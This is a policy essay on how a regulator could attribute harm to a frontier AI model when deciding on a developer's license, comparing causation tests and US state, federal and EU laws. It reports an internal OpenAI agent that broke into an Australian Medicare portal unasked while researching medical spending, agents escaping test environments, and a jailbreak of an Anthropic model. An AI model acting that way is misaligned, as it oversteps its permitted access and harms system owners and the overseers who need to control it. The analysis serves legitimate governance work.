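# Attributing real-world harm to a frontier AI model when a developer's license is at stake

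## What is a regulator deciding when it asks whether a model caused a harm?

A frontier AI license would be a government's permission to train or deploy a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. Several laws define frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explained in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that a licensing regime requires a company to get a regulator's permission before it starts certain activities, such as building or releasing systems that are especially likely to threaten national security. The regulator can also withdraw that permission, most obviously after a serious harm.

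Most harms, though, reach the victim through other people. Suppose someone asks a model for help with a computer worm, the worm spreads, and a hospital loses its records. At least one criminal and perhaps several companies stand between the developer and the hospital. Before it reopens the developer's license, the regulator needs a rule for deciding whether to attribute the hospital's loss to the model. Courts have long experience with such questions, but mostly to decide who pays whom, which is not the purpose of a license decision.

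### From notice to revocation

No legislature appears to have enacted a general license for frontier developers as of December 2026, so the steps that would follow a harm have to come from licensing law in other fields. First, the regulator has to learn of the event, and the developer has to learn what the regulator holds against it. Before a US federal agency starts proceedings to suspend or revoke a license, the Administrative Procedure Act generally requires it to tell the license holder in writing which facts or conduct are at issue and give it a chance to comply. The Act makes exceptions for willful conduct and for cases where public health, interest or safety requires otherwise.

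The regulator then opens a license review. It may take no action, add conditions such as closer monitoring or a narrower group of customers, suspend the license temporarily, or revoke it permanently. After several AI agents broke out of their test environments in 2026, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) called for mandatory incident reporting, the ability to investigate serious incidents, and well-defined government responses. Without mandatory reporting and the ability to investigate, a regulator would seldom reach the question of whether a model caused a harm.

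A review takes up the time of the developer's lawyers and engineers, while revoking a license can take a product away from hundreds of millions of people. A regulator could reasonably accept a looser causal link for opening a review than for revoking a license. Anyone proposing a test of causation therefore needs to state which step it would allow.

### Licensing without a licensing law

The United States has something close to a licensing system with no statute behind it. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary process for the government to vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A commentary in Just Security noted that the administration could not lawfully have created one without existing statutory authority or a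 new act of Congress.

Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for all customers. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to the most advanced models. The department lifted the controls at the end of June after reviewing the national security concerns, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

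The basis for the action is still partly a matter of inference. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details. The company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, which essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and Anthropic found that other public models could spot them without a jailbreak. It added that nobody had shown it a worrying jailbreak that led to a harmful result. This is all the account of the company, which had every reason to minimize the finding. The administration's account concerned Anthropic's behavior more than its models. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the vulnerabilities for a loss of government trust, according to Lawrence (2026),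 in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Neither account involves a harm that had already happened, and nobody appears to have attributed one to either model.

Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI opened its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, whose participation it had shared with officials. It did not launch them more widely until the administration approved the release in July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* takes its title from this pattern. The label fairly describes who holds the power, but the arrangement lacks most of what would let a developer contest a decision. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that in mid-October the government had still not published its framework, and outsiders could not tell which models it covered.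 Export controls are also largely exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act's notice rule under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

A government can evidently pull a model without a theory of causation, but it needs one to explain to the developer and to a court why one event justifies that step and another does not. In June, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process, but argued that if a single narrow jailbreak were enough to justify pulling a model, the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

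### Factual cause and legal cause

Lawyers distinguish two kinds of cause. A factual cause is something that helped bring the harm about. A legal cause, or proximate cause, is a factual cause whose link to the harm is close enough or foreseeable enough for the law to attach consequences to it.

If a criminal used a model to write the worm that hit a hospital, the factual causes of the harm include the model's output, the criminal's laptop and the hospital's failure to update its software. Good records could in principle show whether each one played a part, but not which of them should count as a legal cause. To decide that, courts have relied heavily on foreseeability. The modern trend in US law, as van der Merwe and colleagues summarize it, is that a third party's misuse cuts off a defendant's liability if the defendant could not have foreseen it. AI companies would find it hard to argue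 that they could not have foreseen misuse, since many have publicly acknowledged that people may misuse their models. But foreseeability is a flexible standard, and some courts have shielded gun makers from liability for misuse that anyone could foresee, partly because they thought such liability would be bad for society. A regulator should acknowledge that it is making the same kind of choice when it decides that a model was the legal cause of a harm.

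It can also be unclear what the "cause" is supposed to be. In one hypothetical case from van der Merwe and colleagues, a criminal could not have made a worm without access to the AI system, or could not have made it if the system had carried reasonably effective safeguards. The first claim is about the model's existence, and the second is about the developer's precautions. A court hearing a negligence suit mostly wants to know about the precautions. A regulator may want to know about both, because they point to different remedies. If better safeguards would have stopped the worm, a new license condition may be enough. If no available safeguard would have stopped it, the regulator has to ask whether anyone should be offering the model.

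### The people between developer and victim

A typical chain starts with the developer, which trains the model. A deployer makes the model available, for example by building it into a product or service. A fine-tuner may train it further, producing a new model called a derivative. The user then asks the model for something, and the victim is last in the chain. If the developer releases an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, one person can be deployer, fine-tuner and user at once, outside the developer's control. Cloud providers, chip makers and suppliers of tools for AI agents are also involved.

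Each extra person in the chain between the model and the harm makes their own choice, which weakens the case for holding the developer responsible. Each also makes it harder to find out what happened. For example, someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that the thief used AI, let alone which company's model.

The breach of an Australian government website in June 2026 had almost none of this. According to the transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) on September 24, an OpenAI agent (a model that takes actions on its own to carry out tasks) gained unauthorised access to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent opened both public and non-public files, but the government did not believe at that stage that it had reached any personal information.

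*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) sets out the sequence of events, drawing on documents that a minister later tabled in parliament. The agent was internal to OpenAI, lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, and had the task of researching medical spending. Early on June 19, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found a way to make the Medicare portal's server carry out instructions without an account or password. OpenAI says the agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On September 10 the company emailed a public tip-off address at Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal. Staff there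 noticed the email the next afternoon, and word took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

No malicious user was involved in this incident. OpenAI trained the model and ran the agent, and nobody asked it to break in. The portal's weakness was also a factual cause, so even the shortest causal chain has more than one cause, but few people would say that a security weakness excuses a break-in. Foreseeability is easy to establish too, because van der Merwe and colleagues had already imagined in 2024 a model that pursues an innocuous goal by hacking, against the wishes of both its user and its developer. If OpenAI had held a license, the argument would have been mainly about whether a breach with so little visible damage was serious enough to count, rather than about attribution.

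The regulator would also have had to decide what the license covered. Washington's informal system governs the release of models to the public. The agent in the Medicare case was running inside the company, so a license that covers only deployment to customers might not have applied to it.

### What a license decision is for

A court awarding damages looks back at an injury and asks whether the defendant should pay the plaintiff for it. By that measure, the Medicare breach caused little compensable harm beyond the cost of investigating it and repairing the portal. A regulator reviewing a license asks whether the developer can be trusted to continue the activity. It need not compensate anyone, and the size of the injury is only part of what it considers. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet,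 found the episode significant less for its immediate effects than for what it revealed about the country's preparedness. It also found the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate.

That difference in purpose changes which facts matter. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized to Australian parliamentarians in October and described new internal measures against rogue agents. Those measures would not reduce any compensation due for the damage the agent had already done in June, but they might be the most important evidence in a license review. At least four weeks also passed between the internal record of the breach and the email to Services Australia. That delay did not cause the breach, but a regulator could fairly hold it against the company more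 than the breach itself.

A regulator can also act where lawsuits for damages are ineffective. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no added reason to guard against a catastrophe that would bankrupt it many times over. Courts also have difficulty with harms such as election interference, which van der Merwe and colleagues note are hard to translate into physical injury or property damage.

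A license regulator could assess a developer's trustworthiness directly from its safety practices, but it still has two reasons to ask whether a model caused a harm. First, a harm is evidence about a developer only if the developer's model contributed to it. If someone would have written a worm just as fast with a search engine, the worm is almost no evidence about the model they happened to use. Second, a causal test limits the regulator's discretion. A license may be worth billions of dollars, and a regulator that could reopen one after any bad event involving AI would have the kind of discretion that critics object to in Washington's present arrangement. Near misses and failures to report are also good grounds for a review, and they need no causal test. Australia has accepted its review's recommendation to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents, though it had created no such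 duty when EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) appeared in November.

### Three candidate standards

When someone has been harmed and the causal chain includes other people, a regulator has three main candidates for the causal rule. Under the but-for test, the model is a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it. Under the substantial-factor test, the model is a cause if it contributed more than trivially to the harm. Under a material-uplift standard, the harm is attributable to the model if the model meaningfully raised the harm's chance, speed or scale compared with a stated baseline, such as no AI, public sources only, or the next best model.

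The choice of baseline can decide a case. In June, Anthropic defended Fable by arguing, in effect, that it provided no uplift over other companies' models, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws. An official who compared Fable with a world without AI could have accepted every fact in the company's statement and still concluded that the model made an attacker's work easier.

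## What words do current laws and bills use to link a model to a harm?

Legislators in the United States and Europe have already written language linking a model to a harm, mostly to define what a frontier developer must plan for and report. They did not write it to decide whether a developer keeps its license, so a licensing regulator who borrows a phrase should check what it was originally meant to decide.

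### California moves from "enabled" to "contribute"

California's SB 1047 would have covered critical harms "caused or materially enabled" by a model, such as mass casualties from a chemical weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling such a harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. The word "enabled" suits misuse, where someone else does the damage with a capability the model supplies, and it fits best if that person lacked the capability before. If a trained chemist could have made the weapon anyway and a model saved her a week, the model helped her, but it is a stretch to say that it enabled her. SB 1047's wording therefore leaned toward the but-for test.

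Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law focused on transparency. Its causal wording, archived in AGORA's collection of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is looser. The law defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Saving the chemist a week could count as a contribution, but whether it is a material one is open to argument because the statute does not define "materially". Still, the phrase is much closer to the substantial-factor test than to the but-for test.

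Other parts of SB 53's definition narrow it a good deal. The developer has to report a harm that results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk has to be foreseeable. Harm from a disaster of a kind that nobody could have foreseen does not qualify, even if the causal chain from the model is clear. Foreseeability, which courts usually treat as part of legal cause, therefore helps determine whether there is an incident to report.

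The disaster must also come about in one of three ways:

- The model gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

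In the case of the criminal who asks a model for help with a computer worm, this list matters more than the causal phrase. If he reads the code, fixes it and releases it himself, there is plenty of human oversight, and a worm is not one of the listed weapons. SB 53 therefore does not cover the harm to the hospital, even if the damage runs to billions of dollars and the model wrote nearly all of the code. In effect, California has excluded most human-directed cybercrime without a rule about intervening acts.

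The statute then sets out three exclusions. One covers information that the public can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, the broad class of general-purpose models that includes frontier models. The baseline is therefore what people can find without AI, so Anthropic's defense of Fable, that a rival's model could find the same flaws, would not have helped it here. The rule makes sense because otherwise every developer could point to its rivals, and no one would answer for a capability they all sold. But it also means that a developer may have to answer for a model that added nothing to what a criminal could already get from a competitor.

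Another exclusion covers harm from a model "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute. This mostly repeats the test in the main definition, but it concerns the model's own contribution rather than the developer's activities. If a hospital's scheduling program deletes patient records while a model inside it is only drafting reminder emails, the harm is excluded even though the model was part of the program. The last exclusion, for lawful activity of the federal government, does not concern causation.

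A developer that discovers a critical safety incident has 15 days to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to report, fails to publish required documents or departs from its own safety framework, but contributing to a catastrophe is not in itself a violation.

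### New York writes a rule for intervening humans, then drops it

The New York legislature passed the first version of its RAISE Act on June 12, 2025. As Gluck, in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, set out for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, it used SB 1047's phrase, "caused or materially enabled", for harms that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion in damage. It also contained something that California's law lacked, a test for harm that a human inflicts somewhere between the developer and the victim. Such a harm would not count as the result of the developer's activities unless three conditions held:

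- The developer's activities were a "substantial factor" in bringing about the harm.
- The person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities.
- Someone could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it.

If a man kills 200 people with a nerve agent, and a model solved problems in making it that he could not, the model was very likely a substantial factor in the deaths. The next condition, that the harm be a probable consequence of releasing the model, is harder to meet. Mass murder by any particular customer is improbable, even if it is quite likely that one customer among hundreds of millions will attempt it. The outcome depends on whether the regulator describes the conduct as this man's attack or as an attack by some customer, and the clause, as Gluck reports it, does not specify which. Ordinary tort law is less favorable to defendants because its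 test, foreseeability, is easier to meet.

The preventability condition would have excused a developer whose safeguards were already as good as anyone could reasonably expect. That limit makes sense for assigning blame, but it is an odd way to decide which incidents a regulator hears about. A regulator arguably most needs to know about a mass killing that no available safeguard could have stopped, because tighter conditions on the developer would not prevent the next one.

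Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on December 19, 2025, together with amendments that replaced much of it. The final act uses California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, including "materially contribute", the three ways a disaster can come about and all three exclusions. It drops the rule on intervening humans and the ban on deploying any model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". In a later edition of the comparison, Gluck described the result as a broad standard that eliminated the "substantial factor" and "probable consequence" language.

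Under the final wording, the nerve-agent case qualifies if the model gave expert-level assistance, the developer's activities materially contributed to the deaths, and the risk was foreseeable and material. The regulator does not have to show that the attack was probable or that anyone could have prevented it. A separate subsection says that nothing in the act stops a large developer from asserting that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible. The earlier text could have excluded the killing from the law, so that the developer had no duty to report it as a critical harm. Now the developer must report it within 72 hours and can argue afterward that the killer was responsible.

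That order is better for a regulator, but the RAISE Act has no rule for judging the argument once a developer makes it. The argument also gives a developer little protection from the act's penalties. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but only for failures such as not reporting, making false statements or departing from the developer's own framework. A developer charged with failing to report a killer can't defend itself by blaming him. The argument is more likely to matter in a lawsuit under other law, since the act gives victims no right to sue.

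New York thus loosened its causal test and removed its toughest sanction at the same time. Whether or not anyone traded one for the other, the changes make sense together, because a developer can accept a loose causal phrase if the only consequence is a report but will fight the same phrase if it could lose a product. Using "materially contribute" from these statutes as a test for revocation would apply the phrase to a purpose that neither legislature gave it.

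### Illinois and the European Union

SB 3444, an Illinois bill introduced in 2026, would shield a frontier developer from liability for critical harms caused by its model if the developer had published the required safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A court could find that a model caused a hundred deaths and still award no damages. The bill is about damages, but a licensing statute could have the same structure. A finding that the model caused harm would be enough to open a review, but revoking the license would require a finding of recklessness.

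The European Union's AI Act has the loosest causal phrase of the group. It defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" a listed harm: the death of even one person, serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act doesn't require the system's contribution to be material or specify how it must come about. If a doctor relies on a model's mistaken reading of a scan and the patient dies, the model has indirectly led to the death. The case of the hospital hit by a worm could also qualify if the loss of its records seriously harmed patients, although a developer might reply that a model which did what a criminal asked had neither malfunctioned nor suffered an "incident".

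Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary July 2025 document that companies can follow to show compliance, sets specific deadlines. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harms to health, property or the environment. A reasonably likely causal link is enough to require a report. This standard is sensible for a notification rule, because the logs would be gone by the time a regulator had proof, but it would be far too weak for taking away a license.

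### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), builds on the California wording. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it on July 23, 2026, as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models, after an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The bill was still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September (LegiScan, 2026, *US HB9925*). As of mid-September, none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026,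 *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The bill would stop states from imposing their own requirements on developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. So if Congress passed it, its causal wording would largely replace California's and New York's.

The FRONTIER Act keeps "materially contribute", the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, and the three exclusions, but it changes the part about weapons. It adds cyber weapons to the list, so the criminal's worm could qualify if the damage were large enough, even if a human directed every step. It also requires assistance "that is not publicly available" instead of the "expert-level assistance" that California and New York require.

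Help can meet one of those two tests without meeting the other. A model might give expert-level help that any good textbook also contains, or fairly basic help that exists nowhere else. "Expert-level" describes how good the help is, while "not publicly available" describes what the model adds to the alternatives, which makes it a rough uplift standard. But the bill does not state which alternatives count. Suppose a novice sends a model a photograph of a failed bacterial culture, and the model works out what went wrong. The underlying facts may be in a library, but he could not have had his culture diagnosed there. A rival company's chatbot might have diagnosed it, and the bill leaves unclear whether that would make the assistance publicly available.

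The bill's exclusion for public information counts only sources "other than a foundation model", which suggests that the drafters meant to compare models with a world without AI. But the phrase about assistance lacks that qualification, so a developer's lawyer could argue that other models count. If they do, the definition narrows whenever a capable competitor appears. Help that was unavailable in January could become publicly available in June because another company released an open-weight model, even if the first developer's model and safeguards hadn't changed. Repeating the exclusion's qualification in the phrase about assistance would fix this.

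### Triggers that need no harm

The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident. Only one, harm from the materialization of a catastrophic risk, involves any damage. The other three are unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine how it behaves), loss of control of a model, and a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to produce it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer would have 72 hours to report an incident after learning enough to form a reasonable belief that it occurred.

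California and New York have nearly the same list, but in both states a theft of weights or a loss of control counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Deception is the only event on either list that counts without any resulting harm. New York's 2025 text had been more demanding. As Gluck summarized it, developers would have had to report events such as the escape of model weights, a critical failure of controls or a model acting on its own initiative, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

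The breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal apparently hurt nobody, so it would not be a reportable loss of control under SB 53. It probably would be under the FRONTIER Act, if the model was large enough for the bill to cover, because the agent broke into a government server while researching medical spending, which its developer did not want and did not stop. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, so a report would have been due by August 15 at the latest, almost four weeks before the company emailed Services Australia. But the report would have gone to the US Commerce Department, and the bill does not require the developer to tell the victim.

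With this kind of trigger, the regulator doesn't have to establish causation, because there is no harm to attribute. But the bill does not define "loss of control", so an agent that reaches one website outside its test environment for a few seconds might qualify. The department could then receive many trivial reports, which seems tolerable for a duty to notify. After a critical safety incident, the department could also order a new outside assessment of a developer in the bill's top tier, which is the closest thing in the bill to a license review.

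### Suspending a model before it does harm

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model on finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could issue a provisional order of up to 45 days before making the full finding. A final order would require a written finding that gives its factual basis. It would last 90 days and could be renewed only on a new finding. The developer could demand an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.

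Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must find that the developer's activities might "materially contribute" to a disaster, but no harm has to have occurred. A past incident is useful only as evidence of that risk. Read literally, the bill may not require much evidence. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as any foreseeable and material chance of contributing to such a disaster. A small but material chance that exists today is present, so on that reading "imminent" adds almost nothing. A court might insist that it mean more, particularly since another part of the bill accepts that a model may carry some catastrophic risk if its benefits outweigh that risk.

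The bill's procedure would still be a large improvement on what happened to Anthropic in June, when, by the company's account, the government sent a letter with no specific details. An order under the bill would have to describe the source of the risk with reasonable particularity. The procedure would also be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration that relied on another ground, such as ordinary export policy, could argue that this limit did not apply.

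### A license for the auditor, not the developer

The bill would require large developers to file a yearly disclosure statement before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model, similar to a requirement in New York. The filing resembles a license, but it covers matters such as ownership and contact details, and the bill would not let the government reject or cancel it because a model turned out to be dangerous.

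The FRONTIER Act would license auditors, which it calls independent verification organizations. A developer would have to hire one if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The auditor would assess whether the developer's safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

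If models that an auditor has verified fail to meet that level, the government must revoke the auditor's license unless the auditor demonstrates that it identified the problem in a report and recommended corrections that would have been adequate. The auditor must also demonstrate that the failure is "attributable to" the developer's not making those corrections, "and not to any deficiency" in the auditor's own work.

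Imagine that an auditor warns a developer in March about a gap in the security of its model weights and recommends an adequate fix. The developer puts it off, and in May a thief steals the weights through that gap. The auditor keeps its license, but it would lose it if the thief had instead used a second gap that the auditor had missed. If the thief needed both gaps, the auditor would probably lose its license as well, because the failure would be partly attributable to a deficiency in its assessment. This rule is much harsher than any of the causal phrases for developers, because the auditor has to prove that no deficiency in its assessment contributed to the failure, even in part.

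Under the same bill, a victim could recover damages from an auditor only for death or serious physical injury "proximately caused by willful misconduct", and would need clear and convincing evidence. An auditor could therefore lose its license over a failure that hurt nobody, yet owe no damages after a catastrophe it carelessly failed to foresee. The drafters evidently thought that licensing and liability for damages call for different causal tests, and that the licensing test can be harder on the license holder.

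They did not extend the idea to developers. If a developer ignored its auditor's advice, the auditor would keep its license, and the developer would have no license to lose. The government could still order a suspension if the risk were imminent, and later regulations could make some corrections mandatory. But the rule would be easy to apply to developers. A licensing statute could presume that a serious failure counts against the developer unless the developer shows that it had found the problem and taken adequate steps, and that someone else's conduct caused the failure.

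| Instrument and status | Causal phrase | Main exclusions | Consequence of a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | "caused or materially enabled" | Information reasonably available to the public from other sources; other software, if the model did not materially contribute | Ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm; civil penalties |
| California SB 53, enacted September 2025 | "materially contribute" | Similar information from non-AI sources; lawful federal activity; other software, if the model did not materially contribute | Report within 15 days; penalties for not reporting |
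| New York RAISE Act as passed in June 2025, per Gluck | "caused or materially enabled" | Harm by an intervening human, unless it met all three conditions | Report within 72 hours; ban on deploying models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| New York RAISE Act, final version | "materially contribute" | Same as SB 53 | Report within 72 hours; penalties for not reporting |
| Illinois SB 3444, introduced 2026 | Harm caused by the model | Harm not caused intentionally or recklessly, if the developer published its safety reports | Liability for damages where the shield does not apply |
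| EU AI Act, in force, with the voluntary Code of Practice | "directly or indirectly leads to" | None comparable | Report within 2 to 15 days under the Code; fines for breaching the Act's duties |
| FRONTIER Act, introduced July 2026 | "materially contribute" | Same as SB 53; weapons assistance must also be "not publicly available" | Report within 72 hours; possible new assessment; suspension only for imminent catastrophic risk |

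## Would the harm have happened without the model?

Courts almost everywhere use the but-for test, under which an act counts as a cause of harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. Robertson (2009), writing about negligence, cites the legal scholar Guido Calabresi on the test's "virtual universality". To apply it, a regulator has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the model, so the result depends heavily on how the regulator chooses to imagine that alternative.

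### Running the test on a computer worm

Suppose a criminal has written a computer worm that crashes before it can spread, and he has made no progress on it for two months. In March he gives the code to model A, which finds and corrects the error. Three days later the worm reaches a hospital and destroys its patient records. In April the hospital installs a software update that would have kept the worm out.

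A regulator could apply the but-for test in four steps:

1. Identify the harm, which is the loss of the hospital's records.
2. Identify the possible cause, which is A's correction of the code.
3. Imagine that A had not made the correction, and change nothing else.
4. Decide whether the hospital would probably have lost its records anyway.

The criminal had made no progress in two months and had only a few weeks left before the update. Without A, he would probably have missed his chance, so A is a but-for cause.

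The case is harder if the hospital never installs the update. The criminal might then have fixed the worm himself by June, in which case A only brought the loss forward by three months. A caused the harm if it is defined as the loss of the records in March, but may not have if it is defined as their loss at any time. Courts do not excuse a poisoner just because the victim would have died one day, so it is reasonable to give timing some weight. But a regulator could get whatever answer it wanted by adding enough detail to the definition of the harm. For example, if it defined the harm as the loss of the records to a worm containing A's code, A would be a cause by definition.

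The regulator also has to choose what to change in step 3. It could remove model A, remove every comparable model, or leave A in place and correct only what the developer did wrong. According to Robertson, a court in a negligence case imagines the defendant's conduct corrected just enough to make it non-negligent, changes nothing else, and considers whether the injury would probably still have occurred.

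These choices lead to different results, as the table shows for five versions of the worm case. B and C are rival models.

| Facts | Remove A | Remove all comparable models | Give A adequate safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A could fix the worm, and adequate safeguards would have made it refuse | Harm avoided | Harm avoided | Harm avoided |
| Only A could fix the worm, and no available safeguard would have caught the request | Harm avoided | Harm avoided | Harm still happens |
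| B and C would have fixed it just as readily | Harm still happens | Harm avoided | Harm still happens |
| B and C had the skill but would have refused, as A would have with adequate safeguards | Harm avoided | Harm avoided | Harm avoided |
| A search engine would have been enough | Harm still happens | Harm still happens | Harm still happens |

Suppose a criminal used model A to cause harm but could have turned to models B and C instead. A is a but-for cause of the harm only if B and C would have refused to help him. A careless developer is therefore less likely to be found responsible under this test if its rivals are careless too, even though its own conduct may be the same either way.

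### What "results from" means in US law

If a licensing statute covered harms that "result from" a model, a US court would probably read the phrase as a but-for test. The leading authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Burrage v. United States* (2014). Joshua Banka bought heroin from Marcus Burrage and died the next day after a binge that also included oxycodone and other drugs. Federal law set a 20-year minimum sentence if death "results from" the use of the drug sold. Two medical experts testified that heroin had contributed to the death, but neither could say that Banka would have lived without it. The trial judge told the jurors that a contributing cause was enough, and they convicted Burrage.

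The Supreme Court reversed that conviction. Justice Scalia's opinion compared the case to a baseball game in which the visiting team's first batter hits a home run. If the team wins 1 to 0, anyone would agree that the victory resulted from the home run, but hardly anyone would say so if the team wins 5 to 2.

The prosecution argued that heroin only needed to contribute to a mixture of drugs that, as a whole, was a but-for cause of the death. The Court rejected this reading of the statute, and doubted it would be good policy, because the prosecution could not specify how large the contribution had to be. The Court asked whether it would be enough if the drug had made death 50 percent more likely, and continued, "Fifteen percent? Five? Who knows." A regulator estimating how much a model raised the chance of an attack will have much the same kind of evidence.

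*Burrage* was a criminal case, and the Court relied partly on the rule that courts resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. Justice Ginsburg, joined by Justice Sotomayor, agreed with the result on that basis but did not accept that the same words must have the same scope in every law. Since suspending a license is not a criminal punishment, a court could read "results from" more loosely in a licensing statute. That would be surprising, though, because the majority drew on civil discrimination cases in which the Court had already read "because of" as a but-for test.

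The U.S. Supreme Court also pointed out that Congress could have written "contributes to" if it had wanted a looser rule. California's and New York's laws use "materially contribute", so a developer probably could not escape its reporting duty under them just by showing that the disaster would have happened anyway.

### When another model would have done

Suppose, in the worm case, that B and C would have fixed the code as readily as A did. Without A, the criminal would have used B, and the hospital would still have lost its records. A is therefore not a but-for cause, and the regulator cannot review its developer's license. B and C are not but-for causes either, because the criminal never used them. If the regulator tested each model separately, it would conclude that none of them caused the harm, even though the hospital would have kept its records if none of the three had existed.

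Anthropic defended Fable in June with a similar argument, which gets stronger for every developer as more capable models come onto the market. Once two equally helpful models are on sale, each developer can argue that the user could have done the same harm with the other's model.

A regulator could restore the causal link by removing all three models from the counterfactual together, but this would implicate too many companies. B's developer would share responsibility for a crime in which nobody used B. The prosecution's theory in *Burrage* was more plausible, since all the drugs in the mixture had at least been in Banka's body. Removing every comparable model can help a legislature decide what to license by showing whether a capability is dangerous, but it cannot show which developer's license to reopen.

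### Overdetermination, preemption and the NESS test

Courts faced this problem long before AI. In the standard example, two fires merge and burn down a house that either fire would have destroyed by itself. Lawyers call a harm overdetermined when two or more causes would each have been enough to produce it. The house would still have burned down if only one of the fires had been absent, so the but-for test leads to the absurd conclusion that neither fire was a cause.

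In another example, someone poisons a woman's tea, but a gunman shoots her dead before she drinks it. The shooting preempts the poisoning, meaning that it produces the harm before the poison has any effect. The gunman, not the poisoner, obviously killed her. But she would have died even without the shot, so the but-for test wrongly implies that the gunman did not cause her death.

Wright and Puppe (2024), in *Causation*, argue that lawyers should replace the but-for test with a fuller one called NESS, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". To apply it, the regulator looks for a set of conditions that actually occurred together and were enough to produce the harm. Anything the set needed to be enough is a cause, even if some other set might have produced the same harm later or at the same moment.

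The worm is a case of preemption, because A corrected the code before the criminal had any reason to try B or C. His faulty worm, A's correction, his decision to release the worm, and the hospital's outdated software were together enough to destroy the records. Without A's correction, the other three would not have been enough, because the worm would have crashed, so A is a cause. B and C are not causes, because nobody sent them the code and they never corrected it. The regulator therefore has a causal reason to review only the license of A's developer.

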